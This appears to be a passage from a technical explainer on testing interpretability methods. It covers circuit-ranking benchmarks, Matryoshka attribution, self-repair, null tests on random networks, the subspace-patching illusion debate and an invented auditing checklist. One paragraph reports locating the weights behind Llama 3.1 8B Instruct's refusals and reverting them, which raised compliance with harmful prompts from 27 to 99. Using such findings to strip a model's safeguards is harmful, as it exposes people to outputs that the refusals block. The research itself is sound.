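| Replacement used to rank edges | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
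|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean activation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Learned constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The learned constant is the replacement value that does the least damage to the model's predictions. Rankings based on counterfactual prompts score best in all three CMD comparisons. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the tests also used counterfactual replacements. The last column comes from a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. It shows how often an edge from that circuit outranks one from outside it, with 0.5 as chance. The counterfactual ranking scores worst in this column. The gap is small and comes from only one model, but it suggests that part of the counterfactual ranking's advantage in the other columns comes from matching the test.

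Gradient methods that had done well with counterfactual replacements did much worse when Arora and colleagues replaced activations with zeros in both ranking and testing. AttnLRP did far better in this setting than the expected gradients method, a variant of integrated gradients that samples random points along the line from the baseline to the input.

The score also depends on whether the circuit is built from nodes or edges. In the benchmark, keeping a node means keeping all of its outgoing edges. If 40 later components read a head's output but only two of those connections matter, all 40 count toward the size of a node circuit, while an edge circuit can include just the two. For attribution patching on the names task in Llama 3.1 8B, the CMD is 0.29 for nodes and 0.01 for edges. Because of this difference in counting, the better edge score doesn't mean that the edge estimates are more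 accurate.

Most published scores also average over many prompts, and the result can depend on whether faithfulness is calculated before or after averaging. Suppose replacing every component lowers the logit difference by 8 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and a circuit recovers all 8 on the first and nothing on the second. Averaging the two faithfulness scores, 1 and 0, gives 0.5. Dividing the total recovered by the total drop gives 8/9, or about 0.89. A reader can't tell from either result that the circuit fails completely on the second prompt. To support a claim about one response, researchers need to run the test on that prompt, preferably with several counterfactuals.

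Exact patching of single components doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. On the names task, patching each edge separately gave a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen, where a version of integrated gradients scored 0.02. In the model with the known circuit, patching each edge separately ranked edges worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the poor results arose because the method was so slow that they used fewer examples, and because the effects of separate edges may not predict the effect of removing them together.

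The direction of patching also makes a large difference. When Arora and colleagues ranked nodes by how much damage each did when corrupted, the average CPR was 1.15. When they ranked nodes by how much of the answer each restored in a corrupted run, it was 0.28, about the same as for a random ranking. If an answer needs several components, none of them restores much alone, so the restoration scores contain little information about which ones work together. This can lead to a low CPR even though restoration and CPR both test sufficiency.

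### When later layers compensate

Later layers can partly make up for the removal of a component, an effect known as self-repair. A researcher can measure it by removing a head twice, once with all later components held at their original values and once with them free to change. If the answer's logit drops by 4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, the later components have offset 70% of the drop. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding of roughly this much compensation.

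Normalisation can partly compensate for a head's removal, even without a backup component. Suppose the final activation is (4, 3), the model divides it by its length of 5, and the first entry of the result, 0.8, is the answer's logit. If a head wrote 2 of the 4, removing it leaves an activation of (2, 3) with a length of 3.6, so the logit is 0.55. If the divisor had stayed at 5, the logit would have fallen to 0.4. Dividing by the shorter length therefore restores nearly 40% of the loss.

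Other compensation comes from components that contribute more when an earlier one fails. Rushing and Nanda found that these components sometimes overcompensate. Removing a helpful head then *raises* the answer's logit, so the head looks as if it had worked against the answer.

Self-repair affects the removal test most, because the backups can still respond. In the sufficiency test, researchers overwrite most of the backups along with everything else outside the circuit. This may be one reason methods disagree about head 6 in layer 9 of GPT-2, which belongs to a published circuit for the names task. Arora and colleagues report that AttnLRP and methods that learn from removing many components together rank it highly, while integrated gradients and single-component patching rank it near the bottom.

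### Activations the model never produces

As with single components, replacing activations with zeros or averages can give later layers inputs they never normally receive. For example, the average of the seven points on the weekday circle is its centre, which does not represent any day.

Counterfactual replacement avoids part of this problem because every inserted activation comes from a real run, but the combination of activations is still unnatural. If researchers keep 5% of the components from the webs run and take the rest from the honey run, a later layer might receive "spider" from one head and "bee" from the layer before it. A prompt about a single animal would not normally produce both in that form.

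The logit difference can miss damage to the rest of the output because it compares only two tokens. A circuit could give "8" a higher logit than "6" by the right amount while its most likely next word is nonsense. Researchers can check for this by comparing the circuit's whole predicted distribution with the full model's, for example using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Learning the ranking from interventions

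If single patches miss interactions, researchers can remove many components at once and learn which combinations matter. *Mask learning* gives each component a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of its own activation to keep. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to preserve the model's behaviour, with a penalty for keeping more components. Older versions need careful tuning, and each training run targets one circuit size.

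In September 2026, Arora and colleagues published Matryoshka attribution, which learns one ranking for all sizes. Every component starts with a score of 0, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a pair of prompts, and pick at random how many components to keep, $k$.
2. Turn the scores $s_i$ into mask values $\alpha_i$ that add up to $k$.
3. Run the model, blending each component's activation $h_i$ with its counterfactual activation $h'_i$.
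4. Calculate the logit difference, and use backpropagation to adjust the scores so that it increases.

The formulas for steps 2 and 3 are

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = k, \qquad \tilde h_i = \alpha_i h_i + (1-\alpha_i)\,h'_i$$

where $c_k$ is whatever constant makes the mask values add up correctly. With scores of 2, 0 and −1, the mask is (0.68, 0.22, 0.10) for $k = 1$ and (0.93, 0.66, 0.41) for $k = 2$. Raising $k$ raises every value and never changes their order, so smaller circuits fit inside larger ones like Russian dolls. This restriction probably costs little. Older mask methods don't impose it, but when Arora and colleagues trained two of them at several sizes, the larger circuits contained 97% and 90% of the smaller ones on average.

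The first training step gives, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients. Collecting these gradients without updating the scores gives a CPR of 1.33 for nodes, close to the CPR of ordinary integrated gradients. Full training raises it to 2.06. The improvement therefore comes from the repeated updates, which score each component while the mask is already suppressing others.

The next table shows averages over the benchmark's 12 task-model combinations, on its validation data. DBM and pruning are the two older mask methods, each trained for a single size.

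| Method | CPR, nodes | Compactness, nodes | CPR, edges | Compactness, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.61 | 0.94 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | – | – |
| Pruning | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| DBM | 1.48 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 6.59 | 0.83 |

Matryoshka attribution has by far the highest CPR and leads the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses a hidden test set, with 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its compactness score is only slightly higher than that of integrated gradients for nodes, and it is lower for edges. Choosing small values of $k$ more often during training raises its edge compactness above 0.9 and lowers its CPR only to 6.29.

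Matryoshka attribution's advantage over the two older masks also shrinks when those masks are trained separately for each size. On the test set, it then scored only 0.21 higher than both for nodes, though the separate training runs took about 50 times as much compute. Matryoshka attribution itself needs 500 backward passes for nodes and 5,000 for edges. Its average score hardly changed across three training runs, but its score on the hardest science questions had a standard deviation of 0.43 around a mean of 2.50.

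Training with blended activations may also create unnatural states, since the model may never produce a point halfway between two real activations. Arora and colleagues tried a version that either keeps or replaces each component completely during the forward pass. Its CPR was 1.96 for nodes and 6.88 for edges, so blending isn't responsible for the high scores.

Matryoshka attribution learns one ranking for a whole dataset, so it is not a per-example method as it stands. Arora and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict scores for each prompt.

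### Does a high score mean the mechanism was found?

An average faithfulness of 6.59 means that the circuits' outputs favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model's do. Because the training objective rewards this, the method learns to leave out whatever suppresses the right answer, and the remaining circuit exaggerates the model's behaviour instead of reproducing it.

CMD was designed to penalise this. It is the area between the curve and 1, which can't be smaller than the difference between CPR and 1, so a CPR of 6.59 implies a CMD of at least 5.59. A random ranking gets a CMD of about 0.75, so the method with the best CPR does much worse than chance on CMD.

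The objective causes this problem. On ten node-level tasks, Arora and colleagues trained the method to match the full model instead, using either CMD or the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss. The average CPR fell from 1.67 to 0.96 with CMD and 0.98 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while compactness stayed at 0.52. The circuits preserved the right answers just as well without the large exaggeration. An average near 1 can still include overshoots at some sizes and shortfalls at others, but these losses seem better than the logit difference for explaining a model.

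The ranking the method learns also depends on the direction of the test used in training. By default, the method trains by keeping the top components. When Arora and colleagues trained it by replacing them instead, its sufficiency scores got worse and the matching removal scores improved.

A ranking's success at something it wasn't trained for is better evidence that it is faithful. Arora and colleagues used the method to find which weight changes make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse harmful requests. They trained the method on one set of harmful prompts, then restored the selected 1% of weights to their values before instruction training. On a different set of harmful prompts, the compliance score rose from 27 to 99. The score on a test of instruction-following fell only from 75 to 72, compared with 48 when they selected the weights with expected gradients. The selected weights clearly matter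 for refusal in general and are fairly specific to it.

The most direct check is whether a method finds parts that researchers have already identified in another way. For four arithmetic tasks, including addition and counting forward in weekdays, researchers had already used interventions to identify important MLP neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Integrated gradients found these neurons, even though it had the lowest average CPR on the tasks, 1.1. The two older mask methods averaged 2.8 and 3.5 but ranked the known neurons no better than chance.

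Matryoshka attribution matched or beat integrated gradients at finding these neurons, but only with suitable training settings. A common optimiser's default setting makes early updates depend mostly on the sign of each gradient rather than its size, and with that setting the method also did no better than chance. Its CPR was still more than double that of integrated gradients, so CPR alone was not enough to tell which version had found the known neurons.

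## Ruling out explanations that would appear anyway

An intervention test is informative only if a wrong explanation would fail it, and some wrong explanations pass. A method can find tidy features in a network that has learned nothing, and an edit can change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. These two problems need separate controls.

| What goes wrong | Why the explanation still looks good | Control |
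|---|---|---|
| The method finds structure in any network | The structure comes from the text or the architecture | The same analysis on a network with random weights |
| An edit opens an unused pathway | The answer changes as predicted | Patching the whole component, and patching only what later layers read |
| Several explanations fit | Each one passes the test | An intervention for which they predict different results |
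| The reader supplies the meaning | A list of words suggests a story | Blind scoring and predictions about new prompts |

### Networks that have learned nothing

The best-known early example comes from image recognition, where saliency maps highlight the pixels that most influenced a classification. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how, in 2018, Adebayo and others randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that some saliency maps still looked plausible. A map that still looks plausible after the weights are randomised can't be showing what the model learned, even if it closely outlines the object in the photo.

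Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to sparse autoencoders. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the activations of the same models after replacing the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

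For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the feature. To score the description, the researchers marked tokens in further texts and asked the language model which of the marked tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. A control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector scored close to chance, which shows that the test can produce low scores.

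The overlap probably arises because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to "spider", and the description "the word spider" will be accurate, although the network has learned nothing about spiders. Heap and colleagues found some support for this. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the randomised models they still responded to only one or a few.

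The result is a much stronger objection to using the description score as evidence of learning than to sparse autoencoders themselves. Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. The gap in scores between trained and random models was also wider for their smaller models, and they cite an earlier study in which the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers well.

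### The dead salmon and the null test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. This happened because the analyses made so many comparisons. If an analysis tests 1,000 locations that contain no signal and accepts any result with a 5% or lower chance of occurring by accident, about 50 will pass.

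*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same weakness and proposes a statistical test:

1. Choose a number $T$ that measures how good the explanation is. For a probe it could be accuracy, and for an attribution method it could be the correlation between its scores and the effects of real patches.
2. Calculate $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the real model.
3. Make $B$ null models, which keep the architecture but lack the mechanism in question, and run the whole method on each.
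4. Count how many null models do at least as well, and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 null models, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough to pass the usual 5% threshold.

The test changes how some familiar probing results should be interpreted. Probes on every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing. But none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies, although the later layers looked better. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

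In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. The null models kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything after them. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the random layers. Probes on the trained model's last layers did significantly better than those on the random ones, so the trained layers add spatial information, but much of what a probe finds in them was already in the embeddings.

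The null test measures what the trained layers add, so these results don't show that the other layers lack the information. According to the paper, part-of-speech information is largely available from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

The paper argues that many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe size, were themselves statistical controls. This is its response to the objection that the failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. It also concedes that the test isn't meant for exploratory work, and that beating a random network is a low bar.

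Comparison with a randomised model is an especially weak test for explanations of a single response, because a randomised model doesn't answer "8" to the spider prompt and so has no answer to explain. More demanding null models stay closer to the original. Researchers can reinitialise one block of layers, rotate the activations at the layer they are studying, or shuffle the labels they used to find a direction. Each of these tests something different, and several take no more compute than a forward pass.

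### A direction that opens an unused pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction can change the answer as predicted even when the component containing it plays no part in the task.

Suppose an MLP layer has two hidden entries at "is" in the spider prompt. The first is 1 on the webs prompt and −1 on the honey prompt, but the layer's output matrix multiplies it by 0. The output matrix adds 8 times the second entry to the lead of "8" over "6", but that entry is 0 on both prompts. The layer therefore contributes nothing to the lead, and the rest of the model produces a lead of 4 on the webs prompt and −4 on the honey prompt.

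Now patch along the diagonal $d = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, from the honey activation $h' = (-1, 0)$ into the webs activation $h = (1, 0)$:

$$\tilde h = h + (d\cdot h' - d\cdot h)\,d = (1,0) - \sqrt2\,d = (0,-1)$$

| What we patch | Activation afterwards | Lead of "8" over "6" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 4 |
| Both entries | (−1, 0) | 4 |
| First entry only | (−1, 0) | 4 |
| Second entry only | (1, 0) | 4 |
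| Diagonal | (0, −1) | −4 |

The diagonal patch gives exactly the honey prompt's lead, so it looks like a perfect result. It works because the first entry differs between the prompts, the second can affect the answer, and the patch carries the difference from the first to the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction *causally disconnected* and the second *dormant*. The parasite features described earlier also join two unrelated directions, but in their case the model normally uses the second.

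They found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the name-completion task, where the model has to track which of two names came first. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for name order in the hidden activations of an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the share of the correct name's lead that each patch removed. At values above 100%, the wrong name leads on average.

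| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction, minus the part ignored downstream | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar. In the MLP layer, the direction has a large effect that mostly disappears when the researchers remove the part that the output matrix maps to zero. Such directions are easy to find because the matrix turns 3,072 hidden entries into 768 outputs, so it must map at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions to zero. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices.

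The researchers tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates, so overfitting is unlikely to explain this. They expect the illusion in any unused MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They also found it for factual recall, which may explain why editing a layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store.

### Is it really an illusion?

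In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the patch reveals a fact about how the network represents information across many entries.

We can read the two-dimensional example this way too. The webs activation (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which would change the lead by +4 and −4. We could therefore say the layer contains two representations of the animal whose effects cancel, and the diagonal patch reverses one of them. Makelov and colleagues admit that their evidence can't strictly exclude this. They consider it less likely, partly because the effect doesn't depend on the layer's learned weights and partly because near-perfect cancellation in so many layers would be surprising.

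Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component that produces half of the lead matters even if it can't reverse the answer alone. In the factual recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues are right that such a direction may only insert the one answer it was trained on.

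Wu and colleagues' most interesting objection is that the check can reject a faithful direction. They use a toy network from the original paper that copies a number $x$ to its output. The hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the third entry carries the number. Patching that entry from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly gives 5. When they remove the part of that entry's direction that doesn't affect the output, patching gives only 1.8.

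This depends on whether the remaining vector is rescaled. They leave it at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1. When the remaining vector is rescaled to length 1, it gives 5, and the faithful direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because the network's single output depends on only one direction and both remainders point along it. This check therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

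Patching the whole component is a simpler control, and the more relevant one for a question about one response. If replacing the layer's entire output with its output on the honey prompt doesn't change the answer, the layer doesn't explain why the answer was "8" and not "6", unless another component compensates. This control isn't decisive either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole activation it belongs to. It also notes that checking the size of an edit wouldn't catch a misleading patch, because these patches are never longer than the normal difference between two activations.

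Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can send information past the patch at that position.

### Several explanations for one network

Even when every intervention is sound, the evidence may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search thoroughly. They tried both of the usual strategies, finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting with an algorithm and then looking for it in the activations. Neither gave a unique result:

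- several circuits reproduced the same behaviour;
- a single circuit had several interpretations;
- several algorithms aligned causally with the same network;
- one algorithm aligned with different subspaces of the network.

Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that receives 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output is still always correct if we keep only A and set B to 0, or keep only B and set A to 0. Both circuits are perfectly faithful and equally small, but neither fully describes the network.

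Interventions can tell these circuits apart. If we give the network a 0 but set A to 1, it outputs 1. The circuit that contains only B predicts 0, so this rules it out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A. This was easy because we knew which two nodes to change, but in a language model, most of the work is finding the right interventions.

It is just as hard to tell from a network's outputs which algorithm it uses. To decide whether exactly one of two statements is true, a network could check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. It could also check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and answer yes if either check passes. The two algorithms give the same answers on all four possible inputs but compute different intermediate values. Researchers usually try next to align those values with the network's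 activations, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one algorithm could pass this test too, even without the unrestricted maps that can align any network with any algorithm.

How much rival explanations matter depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic position that an explanation only has to predict or control the model, so two circuits that do this equally well are both acceptable. But someone who wants to know whether a model refused a request *because of* the person's nationality needs to rule out the rival explanations. It is also unclear how far results from tiny networks apply to large ones, where nobody can search all the alternatives.

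### A limit on attribution scores

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that scores for input features can leave a model's behaviour almost completely open. Their main theorem applies under these conditions:

- The method is *complete*, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline.
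- The method is *linear*, meaning that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The model comes from a class that is at least mildly rich, which roughly means that its members can bend in many ways.
- We make no strong assumptions about the data or the training algorithm.

We then cannot conclude that seeing the scores helps someone predict how the model would respond to a changed input better than by guessing. Integrated gradients satisfies the first two conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

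Two models with a single input $x$ show the problem. The baseline is $x = 0$ and the actual input is $x = 1$. The first model outputs $x$. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1. But increasing the input slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

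The theorem doesn't rule out every way of drawing conclusions about a model. Patching directly measures the effect of one specific change, so that effect doesn't have to be inferred. Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and in the example they correctly give slopes of 1 and −2 for small changes. A researcher with good reason to think a model is nearly linear between two inputs can also draw conclusions from the scores. However, Bilodeau and colleagues show that these methods still go wrong with significant probability even for some very simple models.

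Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods built on the common axioms, including completeness, tend to produce similar attributions, so two of them can agree because they share assumptions.

### When the reader supplies the meaning

It is easy to invent a story that explains a list of top tokens. A lens can produce hundreds of lists for one short prompt, and if one in 20 looks meaningful by chance, a researcher will find dozens that do. This is the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study, except that a person judges each result instead of a statistical test.

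Selecting examples hides the cases where an explanation fails. Researchers often label a feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly, but Makelov and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which this method gave the same neuron conflicting meanings in different datasets.

Blind scoring keeps a reader's expectations from influencing their judgment. For example, someone who wasn't involved in the research could be shown lens readouts from 20 prompts, each next to four possible prompts, and asked to pick the one it came from. Guessing would give about five correct matches, so 14 would be good evidence that the readouts carry information about their prompts. Heap and colleagues used a similar automated method. Their results with random networks showed that a good blind score means a description fits, but doesn't establish that the model learned the feature or uses it.

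Predictions about new prompts are a stricter test, especially predictions that something won't happen. If a feature stands for spiders, it should be active on "eight-legged arachnid" and inactive on "web page". A researcher who checks only texts about spiders could easily mistake a feature that responds to the word "web" for a spider feature. Researchers have to make their predictions before they see the results, and they should report every prompt they tried.

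Researchers can also test the whole procedure, including the analyst, by building or training a model to use a particular mechanism and seeing whether the analyst can find it without being told what it is. It helps to include a copy without the mechanism, because an analyst who knows that something is there will usually find something. The benchmark model with a known circuit allows this kind of test.

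In the even simpler toy network that copies a number, the designers know that the third entry carries the number. But patching along the diagonal of the first two entries also changes the output from 1 to 5, so the output alone doesn't show which direction was planted. Makelov and colleagues add that rotating the hidden layer's coordinates swaps the two directions. Even a planted mechanism is therefore "known" only relative to a choice of parts. Planted mechanisms are also probably simpler than the ones models learn, so a method that recovers them may still fail on a real model.

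### A checklist for one claim

In an invented example, an online shop's assistant answers "No" when asked whether a customer qualifies for a refund. An auditor claims that it did so because it represented the customer as a fraudster. The auditor used distributed alignment search on 500 pairs of requests to find a "fraud" direction in the MLP at layer 20, then replaced the value along that direction with the value from a similar request that got a "Yes". This patch reduced the lead of "No" over "Yes" from 3.0 to 0.9. The Jacobian lens also listed "fraud" among its top ten words.

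1. Work out what the comparison can explain. In the refused request, the delivery address didn't match the card. In the approved one it did, and everything else was identical. The patch can therefore only trace the effect of the mismatch.
2. Count the attempts. The auditor tried 32 layers and reported the best one. With layer 20 fixed in advance, the patch lowers the lead by a median of 1.8 on 20 rewordings of the request, so the result wasn't just a lucky choice of layer.
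3. Patch the whole component. Replacing the entire MLP activation lowers the lead by only 0.1. Removing the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores cuts its effect from 2.1 to 0.3. The direction probably opens an unused pathway, so the auditor repeats the search in the residual stream. There the new direction lowers the lead by 2.4, the part that later layers read by 2.2, and the whole activation by 2.7.
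4. Run a null test. The auditor repeats the residual-stream search 99 times with the fraud labels shuffled. Three of the resulting directions lower the lead by at least 2.4, so $\hat p$ = (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The labels seem to matter, but the margin is small.
5. Test the most plausible rival. The direction could stand for mismatched addresses instead of fraud. On 20 new requests with innocent mismatches, such as gifts, it is active in 18. On 20 with obvious signs of fraud and matching addresses, it is active in 3. The label "fraud" is wrong.
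6. Check the words blind. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes reads the lens output for 20 other refund requests and finds "fraud" in 15, including most of the approved ones. The word probably reflects the topic of refunds.
7. Patch in the other direction. The approved request has a lead of −2.0, so the full gap is 5.0. Inserting the refused request's value along the direction raises the lead only to −0.9, which is 22% of the gap. Other pathways must matter too.
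8. Rewrite the claim to fit the results. The mismatched address contributed to the "No", partly through a residual-stream direction that tracks such mismatches. The auditor has no good evidence that the model represented this customer as a fraudster.
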